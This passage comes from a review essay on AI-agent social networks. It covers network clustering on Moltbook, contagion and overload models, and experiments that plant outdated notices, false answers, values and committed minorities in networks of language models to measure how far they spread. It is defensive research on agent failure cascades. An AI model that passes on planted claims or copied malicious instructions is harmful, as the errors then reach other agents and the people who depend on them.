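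Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, applied this stricter test to 17,417 agents and 161,320 one-way links. They rewired the network at random but kept each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links. The real network was substantially more clustered than the rewired versions and divided more clearly into communities. This is the best evidence that Moltbook had some clustering beyond what its hubs produce.

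Hou and Ji also counted the patterns of links within groups of three agents, and this count conflicts with their clustering result. Triangles were rarer than in the rewired networks, and so were groups with only two of the three links. These two findings are hard to reconcile, because if every agent keeps its number of links, fewer triangles should generally mean more of the incomplete groups. The clustering result is probably more reliable, since it used the whole network, while the count used a random sample of 5,000 agents.

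Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, also found fewer triangles than expected. They used data from January to March and compared the network with 1,000 randomised versions that kept the agents' degrees. But they treated a post's author and everyone who commented within an hour as one group, whereas Hou and Ji counted only direct replies. If ten agents comment on a post within an hour, they and its author form a group of 11 under Lu and Meng's method, but a star under Hou and Ji's. The two studies may therefore conflict because they define links differently, or because the forum changed after its first week.

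### The Pilot Protocol

The Pilot Protocol, a network for direct connections between agents, is a second live example. A study of 626 of its agents found a clustering coefficient of 0.373, with 65.8% of the agents in the largest connected part. Agents outside that part have no path to those in it, so at least 45% of all pairs have no path between them. The study doesn't report a path length, so it can't establish that the network is a small world.

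The study's author has a stake in the protocol, so independent measurements would be useful. There are also signs that scripts created some of the links, and a script can easily produce high clustering without any agent choosing a partner. If a script linked each new agent to the three that joined just before it, the network would closely resemble the ring in the Watts–Strogatz construction, with a clustering of about 0.6.

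### Other explanations for the pattern

Forum design explains part of Moltbook's structure. A comment on a post links the commenter to the author, so a popular post creates a star, with many commenters linked to one author. Posts are also concentrated. In Holtz's data, one community contained 67.8% of them, so many agents are likely to come across the same authors.

Lu and colleagues argue that cohesive groups are lacking because of how interactions are designed, not because of the models' ability. They placed 22 language models in pairs, stars and small groups, and found almost the same structure whichever model they used. The structure was bound to be similar because the experimenters had decided who could talk to whom. When Alisch and colleagues let agents choose, the number of lasting partners varied enormously between models. Alisch and colleagues also found direct evidence that design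 matters, since agents that had only the public feed formed more lasting pairs and larger groups in which everyone was in contact.

Copied messages could explain some of the hubs. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. The most common one appeared 2,623 times. An account that pastes the same text under thousands of posts gains thousands of links and shortens paths across the forum, but it isn't choosing partners the way the economic models assume.

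People may also have caused some of the links. Lu and colleagues found that 35.2% of the agents with profiles had a verified Twitter/X account, which indicates a human operator. They also checked for four signs of coordinated fake accounts, such as duplicated content and synchronised posting, and 66.1% of agents showed at least one. Without these agents, the average group around a post shrank from 9.9 members to 5.5, but links were still distributed very unequally. Hou and Ji regard Moltbook as a mixture of human and AI activity because people write its agents' prompts and goals.

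If one person runs many accounts that comment on each other, those accounts form a dense group that would resemble an island with low-cost internal links. But the person would have chosen the links, and the accounts would serve that person's interests rather than their own.

Finally, the models may imitate human behaviour. Their training data contain many online discussions and descriptions of friendships, so a preference for friends of friends is not surprising. Papachristou and Yuan point out that people form communities partly because they can maintain only a limited number of relationships, a limit that language models don't share. A model could still copy the kind of network that this limit produces among people.

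Imitation doesn't fully explain these networks. Moltbook's agents reply to each other much less often than people do on some social networks, but 82% of the direct-message links in Alisch and colleagues' experiment ran both ways. Agents with private messages and lasting memories may be more likely to keep up relationships than agents on a public forum.

### Whether link costs played a part

In the islands model, clustering arises because links cost less within groups than between them. Moltbook doesn't clearly have such a difference. An agent's operator pays for the tokens it uses to read and comment on a post, and these cost about the same whoever wrote the post. Some authors may be harder to find than others, which could act as a cost, but none of the Moltbook studies measured this.

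Experiments also show that agents can form clustered networks without uneven link costs. The agents in Alisch and colleagues' main runs formed a small world although contact had no cost, and the models in Papachristou and Yuan's tests closed triangles although doing so saved them nothing. Finding a small world is therefore not evidence that such costs exist. Uneven costs may still shape networks within and between companies, where outside links need more approvals and integration work, but neither the evidence from Moltbook nor the Pilot Protocol study separates these costs from other influences.

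An experiment could do so by adding link costs to a world like the one Alisch and colleagues built. It might divide 50 agents into ten teams and give them a payoff for reaching others, with δ = 0.8. As in the earlier example with two islands, raising the cost of a link within a team from 0.1 to 0.5 should turn fully linked teams into something close to stars. If agents kept forming triangles at the higher cost, the islands model wouldn't explain that habit.

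## How short paths change the spread of a failure

Whether one agent's failure starts to spread, how fast it spreads and how many agents it reaches are separate questions. Short paths usually make a failure spread faster. Whether they also help it start spreading depends on what makes an agent fail. One bad message is sometimes enough, but in other cases an agent fails only when several neighbours have failed or when it inherits more work than it can handle.

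### Failures that one contact can pass on

The simplest model comes from epidemiology, and *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, applies it to computer viruses. A failed agent has one chance to make each neighbour fail, and each attempt succeeds with transmission probability β. Someone then repairs or disconnects the failed agent, and it plays no further part in the spread.

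To reach an agent t steps later, the failure must pass along a route of t links, which happens with probability β^t. If every agent has d links, d^t such routes start from the first failed agent. Adding up all the routes gives an upper limit on the expected number of failures, including the first:

1 + βd + (βd)² + (βd)³ + … = 1 / (1 − βd), if βd is below 1.

With ten links per agent and β = 0.05, one failure leads to at most two on average, however large the network is.

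When agents have different numbers of links, the largest eigenvalue of the network, λ₁, replaces d. In the long run, each extra step multiplies the number of routes by λ₁. If βλ₁ is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches only a tiny share of a large network. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) show that the same eigenvalue matters in a wide range of epidemic models, including those in which members recover and can fall ill again. They describe λ₁ times a constant for the disease as roughly the reproduction number.

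Path length doesn't appear in this condition. Take the ring of 1,000 agents with ten links each, and swap the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links until the network is random. Every agent still has ten links, so λ₁ is still 10 and the critical transmission probability is still 0.1, although the mean path length has fallen from 50 to about 3. (The Watts–Strogatz construction keeps only the mean degree fixed, so it changes λ₁ slightly.)

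Below the critical value, shortcuts therefore affect where the failures occur more than how many there are. At β = 0.05, the limit of two failures applies to both networks. On the ring, the second failure is at most five places from the first, while in the random network it could be anywhere, perhaps in another company.

Very short paths don't make a failure spread widely if it is rarely transmitted. In a fully linked network of 1,000 agents, every agent is one link from every other, but a failure with a transmission probability of 0.0005 still dies out because each failed agent causes about 0.5 further failures on average.

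Hubs do change the condition. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, can't exceed the highest degree in the network, so a high λ₁ requires at least one well-connected agent. In a star of 1,000 agents, the mean degree is only 2, but λ₁ is about 32, so the critical value of β is about 0.03. Even below that value, the number of failures depends greatly on where the first one occurs. At β = 0.02, Draief and colleagues' formulas give an average of 21 failures if the hub fails first and 1.4 if a spoke does.

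The network of 20 islands in the earlier example, which selfish agents could build, lies between these cases. Each island has five fully linked agents, so without bridges λ₁ is 4 and the critical value is 0.25. Adding the hub's 19 bridges raises λ₁ to about 5.8 and lowers the critical value to about 0.17. Two islands joined by a single bridge have a λ₁ of 4.24, so that bridge barely makes it easier for a failure to spread, though it exposes another five agents.

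### What the condition misses

The condition guarantees that outbreaks stay small below the critical value, but not that they become large above it. It is a mean-field approximation, which adds up average effects and ignores that many routes lead to the same agents. On a ring where transmission is certain, the first failed agent brings down its ten neighbours, but those ten bring down only ten more because most of their neighbours have already failed. In a random network with the same degrees, the first ten would bring down almost 90 more.

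Draief and colleagues use a ring with two links per agent to show how wrong the approximation can be. The failure can move only left or right, and in each direction it stops the first time a link fails to transmit it. The average outbreak on a very large ring is therefore

1 + 2β / (1 − β).

For β = 0.9 this is 19 agents, whether the ring has a thousand members or a billion, even though βλ₁ is 1.8, which is above 1.

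An outbreak on the ring still ends if each agent has ten links, but it takes longer. Fifteen links cross any gap between two adjacent places on the ring, and the failure can't cross if none of them transmits it. At β = 0.2, about one gap in 28 blocks the failure this way, so any outbreak soon reaches such a gap on both sides. For any β below 1, these gaps exist somewhere if the ring is large enough.

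A real network may be too small to contain a gap that blocks the failure. At β = 0.5 only about one gap in 33,000 blocks it, so an outbreak that gets going on a ring of 1,000 agents will probably reach nearly all of them. *Scaling and percolation in the small-world network model* (Newman and Watts, 1999) finds a similar effect of size when only some agents are susceptible, or able to fail. On a ring of 10,000 agents with ten links each, susceptible agents form an unbroken chain once they make up roughly 80% of the total. Long paths alone are therefore poor protection against a failure that spreads easily.

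Shortcuts let a failure jump over the blocked gaps. Moore and Newman (2000), in *Epidemics and percolation in small-world networks*, calculate exactly how many shortcuts are needed for a large outbreak. They treat the outbreak as a percolation problem. They keep each link with probability β, delete the rest, and check whether the remaining links connect a sizeable share of all agents. Shortcuts join the local stretches of the ring that remain connected. A large outbreak becomes possible when each stretch leads to more than one new stretch on average.

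The values below come from their formula for a very large ring on which each agent has four local links. The shortcuts here are added to those links, so they raise the mean degree slightly.

| Shortcuts per 1,000 ring links | Critical transmission probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.37 |

Adding ten shortcuts per 1,000 links to a ring lowers the true critical transmission probability from 1 to 0.63, but hardly changes the mean-field estimate, which is 0.25 without shortcuts. A failure with a transmission probability of 0.7, which would stay local on the original ring, can then reach much of the network.

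Moore and Newman also simulated outbreaks among a million people with ten local links each and one shortcut per 100 links. Every contact passed on the disease, but only some people were susceptible. They calculated that large outbreaks become possible when the susceptible share exceeds 40.1%. When 40% were susceptible, outbreaks reached about 5% of the susceptible people. When 45% to 60% were susceptible, outbreaks typically reached 50% to 100% of them. Among AI agents, the susceptible ones might be those running a model vulnerable to a particular attack. A small increase in that model's popularity could then turn a minor incident into a very large one.

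### How fast and how far a failure travels

If transmission is certain, the number of steps a failure takes to reach an agent equals the length of the shortest path to it. On the ring of 1,000 agents with ten links each, the failure spreads to ten more agents per step and takes 100 steps to reach them all. In a random network with the same number of links per agent, it takes about five. If the operator needs 30 steps to notice the failure and stop it, 301 agents fail on the ring, compared with all 1,000 in the random network.

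Newman and Watts show how shortcuts change the growth. On an endless ring with two local links per agent and one shortcut per 100 ring links, the number of agents reached after r steps is about

50 × (e^(r/25) − 1).

Without shortcuts, a failure reaches 2r agents after r steps. With shortcuts, it reaches about 25 agents instead of 20 after ten steps, and about 2,700 instead of 200 after 100 steps. An operator who judges the danger from the first few steps could therefore badly underestimate it.

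The original small-world study, *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks* (Watts and Strogatz, 1998), includes a similar test using a disease model. An infected person can infect each healthy neighbour with a fixed probability during one period and then drops out. As Watts and Strogatz rewired more links, the disease needed a lower infection probability to reach half the population. When infection was certain, the time to reach everyone fell in much the same way as the mean path length. Rewiring a few per cent of links made the disease spread almost as fast as in a random network. These results agree with Moore and Newman's finding that shortcuts can affect whether a failure spreads widely as well as how fast it spreads, even though the mean-field condition stays the same.

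A failure that has only one route to follow is also less likely to arrive when that route is longer. If it has a 50% chance of surviving each step, it has a 12.5% chance of surviving three steps and about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of surviving 50. In a chain of agents that each rewrite the previous one's summary, an error that almost never reaches the last agent could often reach it if the path were shorter.

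This calculation is misleading for networks with many routes. At β = 0.5, a failure on the ten-link ring can easily travel 50 steps because there are so many routes it could take, even though it would almost certainly die out along any particular route of that length. Path length matters most when there are few alternative routes, or when transmission is too weak for the outbreak to grow.

A failure that takes off needn't reach everyone. In a large, fully linked network, Draief and colleagues find that the share γ of agents in a major outbreak satisfies

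γ + e^(−cγ) = 1,

where c is the reproduction number. For c = 2, γ is about 0.8. The same number is the chance that a failure in a single agent takes off at all, so about one failure in five fizzles out early and the others reach about 80% of the agents. Every path in this network has length 1, so the agents that escape do so by luck.

### Failures that need several sources

An agent that checks a claim with others may accept it only if enough of them agree. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies agents that change state when at least a certain fraction of their neighbours have done so. If this threshold is 20%, an agent with five or fewer links will change after one neighbour does, and Watts calls such agents vulnerable. An agent with six links needs two neighbours to change first.

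A small initial failure can spread widely only if vulnerable agents form a large connected group. The condition resembles a reproduction number. Let p_k be the share of agents with k links, ρ_k the chance that such an agent is vulnerable, and z the mean degree. Following a random link leads to an agent with k links with probability k·p_k/z, and if that agent is vulnerable, it has k − 1 other links along which to pass the failure. The expected number of onward links is therefore

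Σ k(k − 1)·ρ_k·p_k / z,

and large cascades become possible when this exceeds 1.

For a random network and a threshold of 20%, the sum is above 1 when the mean degree is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range the network breaks into pieces, and above it most agents have so many neighbours that one failure among them isn't enough to make the agent fail. At a mean degree of 3 the sum is about 1.9, and at 10 it is only 0.1. Extra links shorten paths in both cases, but above a certain density they prevent this kind of cascade.

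Watts finds that near the upper limit, most initial failures don't spread far, but a few spread to almost the whole network. A long record of harmless failures is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Having many links makes an agent much more likely to start a large cascade near the lower limit, but not near the upper one.

The two islands of five agents show how a threshold can stop a failure at a bridge. An ordinary agent has four neighbours and each bridge builder has five. With a threshold of 25%, one failure brings down its whole island, because each ordinary agent loses a quarter of its neighbours. But the bridge builder on the other island loses only one of its five neighbours, so the failure stops there. With a threshold of 20%, all ten agents fail.

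Centola and Macy (2007) made this argument about small worlds in general in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. They call a behaviour a complex contagion if people adopt it only after contact with at least two others who have. On a ring, a single shortcut can't spread such a behaviour to a distant neighbourhood, because nobody there has a second source. Spreading it takes three links. Two lead to the same person, who adopts the behaviour. The third leads to that person's neighbour, who now has one distant source and one local source, and the behaviour can then spread locally.

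Three randomly rewired links are very unlikely to land in the right places. Rewiring also removes local links that the behaviour needs to spread. On a ring with four links per person, every local link is essential, so moving one can stop the spread. With ten links per person, 15 links join neighbouring groups where three well-placed ones would be enough, so more links can be rewired without stopping the spread.

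Centola and Macy tested this on a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each. When people needed two adopting neighbours before they would adopt, rewiring very few links didn't speed up the spread. Rewiring somewhat more did, but after about a tenth of the links had been moved, the behaviour usually failed to spread at all. Hubs made the spread easier to stop. In a clustered network where a few people had more than 100 links and many had fewer than five, rewiring about one link in 1,000 stopped almost all cascades, because most people had too few links to lose any.

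They also tried giving rewired links half the weight of local ones, since people may trust distant acquaintances less. A behaviour that one close friend could pass on then needed two acquaintances to pass it on, and it spread much like a complex contagion. AI agents that trust outsiders less than colleagues could have the same protection. One message from another company's agent might not mislead them, although the same message from a colleague would.

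### The dispute over long ties

In Centola and Macy's main model, nobody adopts after contact with only one adopter. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, argue that this rule is unrealistic and that small exceptions to it reverse the model's conclusion. In the field data they review, many people adopt after contact with one adopter, and each further adopter raises the rate by less than a factor of five.

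The main example from Eckles and colleagues is a ring of n people with four links each, where a person always adopts a behaviour once two neighbours have adopted it. Starting from two adjacent adopters, the behaviour takes n/2 steps to reach everyone. Eckles and colleagues then keep the links between adjacent people and replace the rest with random ones. They also let a person with only one adopting neighbour adopt with a small probability q at each step, provided that neighbour is adjacent on the ring.

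The behaviour first spreads slowly along the ring. Once about √n adjacent people have adopted it, they have about 2√n long links in total, which form roughly 2n pairs. Each pair has a probability of about 1/n of leading to the same distant person, so there is a good chance that someone far away has two adopting neighbours. That person adopts the behaviour, and it starts to spread from there too. The total time grows roughly in proportion to √n/q, so if q stays the same, a network four times as large takes about twice as long instead of four times.

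In large networks, long links speed up the spread when q, the chance of an exception at each opportunity, is well above 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the network. In simulations with 1,000 people, q had to be more than 0.0074, or about one exception in 135 opportunities. Adding long links to an intact ring speeds up the spread even with no exceptions, because the local routes still work and the long links can combine.

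Rewiring a few links can still slow the spread. If fewer than about √n links are rewired, two of them rarely lead to the same person, and each missing local link leaves a gap where the spread stalls until an exception occurs. This delay disappears in simulations where exceptions can happen on any link, including the long ones.

Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on five sets of real social networks, including 175 Chinese villages, with q = 0.05. In all five sets, randomly rewiring 10% of the links shortened the average time to reach 90% of people. Adding random links also sped up the spread more than adding links that closed triangles. In the Chinese villages, spread was faster with 10% more random links than with 25% more triangle-closing links. The effect was in the same direction when q was 0.001.

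Centola and Macy had also tried noisy thresholds, but found that rewiring still slowed complex contagions and eventually stopped them. People in their noisy model could give up the behaviour again, and were more likely to do so without enough support around them, whereas adoption is permanent in Eckles and colleagues' model. The two results therefore apply to different situations. For most real behaviour, strict thresholds are a less plausible assumption than noisy ones.

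Among AI agents, the effect of short paths therefore depends on whether a mistaken agent recovers. An agent that saves a false claim to its memory and never checks it again is closer to Eckles and colleagues' adopters, while one that starts each task afresh, or regularly compares its beliefs with those of its neighbours, is closer to Centola and Macy's. If their mistakes last, agents that demand two sources but occasionally skip the check may be almost as exposed to failures spreading through shortcuts as agents that never check. Experiments can measure how often language models accept a claim from one source.

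### Which agent failures fit which model

The clearest case of a failure that one contact can pass on is a malicious instruction that makes agents copy it. One contact can also pass on a false claim if the agent that receives it doesn't check it. A loss of service spreads this way too if the agent has no backup provider, and its transmission probability is then close to 1. An agent with a backup fails only when both providers do, which resembles a threshold of two.

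| Failure | What makes an agent fail | Likely effect of a few shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction that agents copy | One message | Faster spread, and sometimes a large outbreak instead of a local one |
| False claim that agents don't check | One message | The same |
| False claim that agents check with a second source | Two sources that agree | Little, unless agents sometimes skip the check |
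| False claim put to a majority vote | More than half of the sources | Little, if each agent has many sources |
| Outage of an only provider | One failed provider | Faster spread |
| Outage when there is a backup | Two failed providers | Little, unless both depend on the same thing |
| Overload | More work than the agent can handle | Depends on spare capacity |

A second source helps only if it is independent. Suppose C asks A and B to confirm a claim, and both heard it from D. A single error by D is then enough to mislead C, even though its two sources agree. This is more likely in a tightly clustered group, where neighbours share many of their sources. Centola and Macy's model counts people who have adopted a behaviour, regardless of where they got it, but the origin of a claim matters a great deal to an agent trying to find out whether it is true.

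The eigenvalue condition can also be misleading when links run in only one direction. In a pipeline where work passes only forwards, no route leads back to an earlier agent, so every eigenvalue is zero. An error by the first agent can still reach every agent after it, although the condition would suggest that no failure can take off. The zero eigenvalues only rule out an error that keeps circulating. For a pipeline, an operator learns more by counting the agents downstream of each one.

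### When the survivors inherit the work

In an overload cascade, a failed agent passes on its work instead of an error. Each agent has limited capacity. When one fails, others take over its tasks, and any that exceed their capacity also fail, which leaves more work for the rest.

In a hypothetical group of ten agents, each can handle 100 tasks an hour and currently handles 80. If a dispatcher always divides the 800 tasks equally, one failure raises the load to 89 each, and a second raises it to exactly 100, which the remaining eight agents can still handle. A third failure raises it to 114, and all seven remaining agents fail at once.

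The result changes if a failed agent's work goes only to its neighbours. On a ring with two links per agent, the first failure gives each neighbour 40 extra tasks. Both then have 120 and fail, and the collapse continues around the ring. With four neighbours, each would get 20 extra tasks and just cope. More links can therefore make overload less likely by spreading the extra work more thinly, but they make a failure that passes by contact more likely to spread widely.

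Path length has little to do with whether such a cascade starts. Suppose a ring and a random network each have 1,000 agents, with ten links and a load of 80 tasks per agent. In both, the first failure adds eight tasks to each neighbour, and no other agent fails. At loads of 95, it adds 9.5 tasks to each neighbour and pushes all ten over the limit. Paths are much longer on the ring, but the first step depends only on the number of links per agent and their spare capacity. Later steps depend on how the extra work overlaps. On the ring, several failed agents pass work to the same few neighbours, while in the random network it goes to more agents.

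Work can also move between services that have no link. If a search service fails and its customers switch to a competitor, the competitor may become overloaded even if the two are far apart, or have no path between them, on a map of which services exchange messages.

*Strategic Network Abandonment* (Lera and Haupt, 2025) studies a related process in which agents leave by choice. Each agent benefits from its neighbours' activity and stays only while that benefit makes the network better than an outside option that keeps improving. When one leaves, the others benefit less, and some may leave too. If agents depend only weakly on each other, each leaves after losing a certain number of neighbours, and an analyst can identify the vulnerable groups in advance.

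If agents depend strongly on each other, one agent's departure affects others throughout the network. Lera and Haupt compare this to models in which all surviving parts share the load of a failed one. In 20 simulated networks built with the same rules and settings, the number of agents declined gradually and then collapsed, at a different point each time. A standard measure of the network's sensitivity to shocks, based on the same matrix of links as λ₁, kept falling before the collapse and gave no warning.

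The agents in these simulations leave voluntarily and carry no load, so the simulations don't predict when a group of AI agents would become overloaded. But they suggest that a map of links may be a poor guide when every departure affects all the survivors. In the example with ten agents and a dispatcher, the load on each agent would have been the useful warning, because it rose from 80% to 100% of capacity before the collapse while every path between survivors stayed the same length.

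## Experiments that plant errors in networks of language models

Researchers have planted false claims in groups of language models and counted the agents that repeated them. A claim usually spreads further when it starts at a hub than when it starts at the edge of the network, and extra links can let it reach more agents. The choice of model and the wording of messages sometimes matter more than the network does. No experiment so far has isolated the effect of short paths, because those that shortened paths also changed the number of links or the clustering, or else didn't plant an error.

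### Errors that start at a hub

In its main experiment, *From Spark to Fire* gave one agent in a team an outdated notice about a data source. The experiment used six common frameworks for building agent teams, and in five of them every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

The notice moved through chains one agent at a time, reached most agents in a star at once after the hub accepted it, and spread through meshes within three steps. It spread faster where paths were shorter, but hardly more widely, because it reached nearly every agent regardless of path length. The comparison is rough because the frameworks also differ in their prompts and roles.

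Where the error started mattered more. In the framework LangGraph, an error planted in the supervisor reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of it. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Path length alone can't explain this gap. If every link transmitted errors equally well in both directions, a supervisor whose errors always spread to its workers would also pass on every error it received from them. The supervisor must have filtered out most of the workers' errors, while the workers accepted the supervisor's.

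Zhang and Krishnamurthy found a similar pattern in a network that language models had formed themselves. False answers from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network than those from agents at the edge, which often stayed contained. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) found that correct information spread best in networks with a few large hubs and capable models in influential positions.

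A hub can also check what it receives. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams whose agents work separately with teams in which an orchestrator cross-checks the agents' reasoning before combining their results. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, the separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and the teams with an orchestrator 4.4-fold.

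A simple model helps to interpret these factors. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each has the same small chance of getting its part wrong, and any uncaught error ruins the result. The job then fails about n times as often as a single agent gets its part wrong. If an orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, the factor falls to about n(1 − d). The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 would correspond to an orchestrator that catches 74% of errors.

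The separate agents exchange no messages, so their high amplification factor comes from many unchecked chances to go wrong, not from an error spreading between them. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the measure, and elsewhere the same study gives the amplification among separate agents as only 4.6%.

### What makes a language model pass something on

The effect of short paths depends on whether an agent needs one source or several before it passes something on. Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured this directly in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They told a small language model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated each question 200 times to estimate the probability of sharing.

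When an agent had more contacts, more of them had to share a post before it was likely to do the same, but they made up a smaller proportion of the total. An agent with 20 contacts needed six or seven of them to share a post before it was more likely than not to share it too, while an agent with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18. The model almost never shared a post when two of its ten contacts had done so, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

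The content of the post mattered just as much. When one of three contacts had shared a post, the model repeated a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of three other posts at most 23% of the time. Baumann and Starnini then ran cascades among 1,000 agents. On a sparse network with an average of two links per agent, the gun-rights post's reach jumped from 1.6% of agents to 73%, while the reach of the other posts grew smoothly with the number of agents that started them. The same agents can therefore need only one source to repeat one message but several to repeat another. These posts were opinions, and the prompt asked agents to maximise engagement, so the figures don't show how readily a model accepts a false fact.

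*ValueFlow* measured how much of a change remains after each step. An agent's susceptibility is how many points its score on a value, such as detachment from worldly concerns, moves when the average score of the answers it reads moves by one point. For three values chosen to cover the range, susceptibility was 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each step passed on these fractions of a change, 94%, 21% and 2% of it would remain after three steps, so path length would matter much more for the third value than for the first. In the experiment, which used layers of five agents, changes in the most susceptible value persisted, while those in the least susceptible one soon faded.

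In a more realistic test, a planner, a drafter and a reviser wrote an opinion piece together. A value planted in the planner's instructions reached the final text almost intact, although the other two agents were not told about it. The earlier measurements would predict this, because both values tested were highly susceptible.

A prediction based on susceptibility and two simple network measures explained only about 12% of the variation in how far a planted change shifted the system's output. Within a given network, changes had more effect if they began at a central agent or one that could reach more of the output agents, and less if the altered agent received input from many others. The networks differed in size, from four to 11 agents, so the results can't be used to rank their shapes. Averages also hide local damage, since the most affected output agent typically moved 2.4 times as far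 as the average one.

Errors can also fade. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three different models answer a question in turn, each building on the earlier answers. In chains of three, the score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models seem to have damaged some correct content while removing errors. The result shows that revision can reduce errors, but not that longer paths do, because every model saw all the earlier answers and the third was therefore only one step from the first.

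### Reliability needs links and containment limits them

Links let agents compare answers, which makes the agents more accurate, but they also spread errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, by Niu, Shu and Zhao, works out when a network can be accurate enough and still limit the spread of errors.

The paper's model follows one false claim, which an agent is unaware of at first. An agent that receives the claim in a message either adopts it and repeats it to its neighbours, or rejects it. An agent that repeats the claim may later correct itself. It then resists the claim, but becomes vulnerable again if it loses the correction. An agent can also check the facts before any message reaches it.

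If all agents are equally easy to mislead, the reproduction number is

R = q·τ·λ₁.

Here τ is the expected exposure over one link during the time an agent repeats the claim, q is the chance that exposure leads a neighbour to adopt it, and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network, as in the previous section. When R is below 1, the claim tends to die out early.

For reliability, each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours' answers. The answers are independent, and each is right with probability p above one half. More neighbours make the majority more accurate, so a target accuracy sets a minimum degree, k*.

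The two requirements conflict because λ₁ is never below the mean degree. If every agent has at least k* links, R is at least q·τ·k*. When this product is 1 or more, no network is both reliable and able to contain the claim. When it is below 1, the safest reliable network gives every agent exactly k* links, if such a network exists. Concentrating added links in hubs raises λ₁ without helping the agents that still have too few neighbours.

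In Niu and colleagues' example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and the target is 90%. Each agent then needs 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12, the result depends on how easily agents adopt the claim:

| Chance of adopting the claim (q) | R with 16 links per agent | Degrees that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

The claim can still spread to many agents when R is below 1. In simulations with q = 1/3, it reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 links per agent and in 19.6% of runs with 30.

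In a group of 32 agents, meeting the reliability target is enough to keep paths short. Any two agents without a link each have 16 neighbours among the other 30, so they share at least one and are two steps apart, however the links are arranged. In a large network, the target doesn't determine path length. With 1,000 agents and 16 links each, the mean path length is about 32 on a ring and about 2.8 in a random network, but majority votes are equally accurate and R is the same. A ring can stop some cascades that would be expected to grow given R, so an operator might use longer paths to contain cascades without losing accuracy. This assumes that neighbours answer independently, which is doubtful if they run the same model.

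Much depends on how agents send messages. In the example above, an extra link adds exposure and leaves the other links unchanged. Niu and colleagues also consider senders with a fixed message budget b, which they divide among their neighbours. An agent with more links then sends less over each one, and

R = q·b

for any network in which every agent can send to at least one other. Density no longer affects the threshold, though it can still affect the outcome. In simulations with R fixed at 1.2, the chance of reaching at least seven agents ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% across degrees. An agent that posts to a channel everyone reads is close to the first case, while one that hands each task to a single colleague is closer to the second.

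### A test with six agents

Niu and colleagues also planted false answers among six copies of Grok 4.3. They used 36 invented questions and three networks: a ring, a network with four links per agent, and a fully linked one. On 12 questions, they did nothing to stop the error. The mean path lengths and clustering in the table follow from the networks' shapes.

| Links per agent | Mean path length | Clustering | Further errors among direct neighbours | Share of the other five agents eventually misled |
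|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.667 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 1.333 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.667 | 33% |

One error caused more errors as agents gained links, but paths became shorter and clustering rose at the same time. The test therefore can't isolate the effect of short paths, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge. Path length can't have affected the first count of errors, because that count covers only direct neighbours.

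The instructions largely determined these numbers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and the false report was rated 80%. Grok followed the more reliable source in all 420 decisions, so only the agents with sources rated 74% and 78% adopted the error. On average, a third of the exposed neighbours did so in every network, so the number of further errors was a third of the number of links per agent. With four links per agent, the error already misled as many agents as it did when everyone was linked, so a fifth link didn't increase its final reach. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but doesn't show how easily a model would believe a false claim without reliability ratings.

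### Minorities that overturn a convention

Researchers can simulate larger networks by replacing live models with records of how they behave. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, did this for a game in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same word from two options. They took the probabilities of each choice from four older models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Once 10,000 agents had agreed on a word, a committed minority always chose the other one. Passaro and colleagues looked for the smallest minority that changed the whole population's choice in at least half of the runs.

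On the network with the most uneven degrees, the median minority was 3% of agents when placed at the hubs, 16% when placed at random and 35% when placed among the agents with the fewest links. On networks with more even degrees, the figures were 6%, 13% and 15%.

The number of links appears to explain most of this difference. In these simulations, an agent with twice as many links takes part in twice as many interactions. In the uneven network, based on the degrees Passaro and colleagues report, the 2.5% of agents with the most links have about 16% of all link ends. The 35% with the fewest links also have roughly 16%, as does a random 16% of agents on average. The minority needed about the same share of interactions wherever it was placed, so fewer agents are needed at hubs even if short paths have no effect.

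Apart from the agents' degrees, the links in these networks are random, so the networks have few triangles and aren't clustered small worlds. Link density had no consistent effect. When each agent had four links instead of being linked to every other agent, the median minority needed to displace the model's preferred word fell from 29% to 13% for Phi-4 but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama.

Passaro and colleagues also reshuffled all links before every interaction, keeping each agent's degree the same. The agents then typically agreed 14% sooner, probably because they no longer had lasting neighbours with whom they could settle on a different word. This control changes how long links last as well as who is connected, so it isn't a test of path length either. Word choice is also an arbitrary convention, so a model has no reason to resist a different word, but it might resist a false claim.

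### Small-world networks of language models

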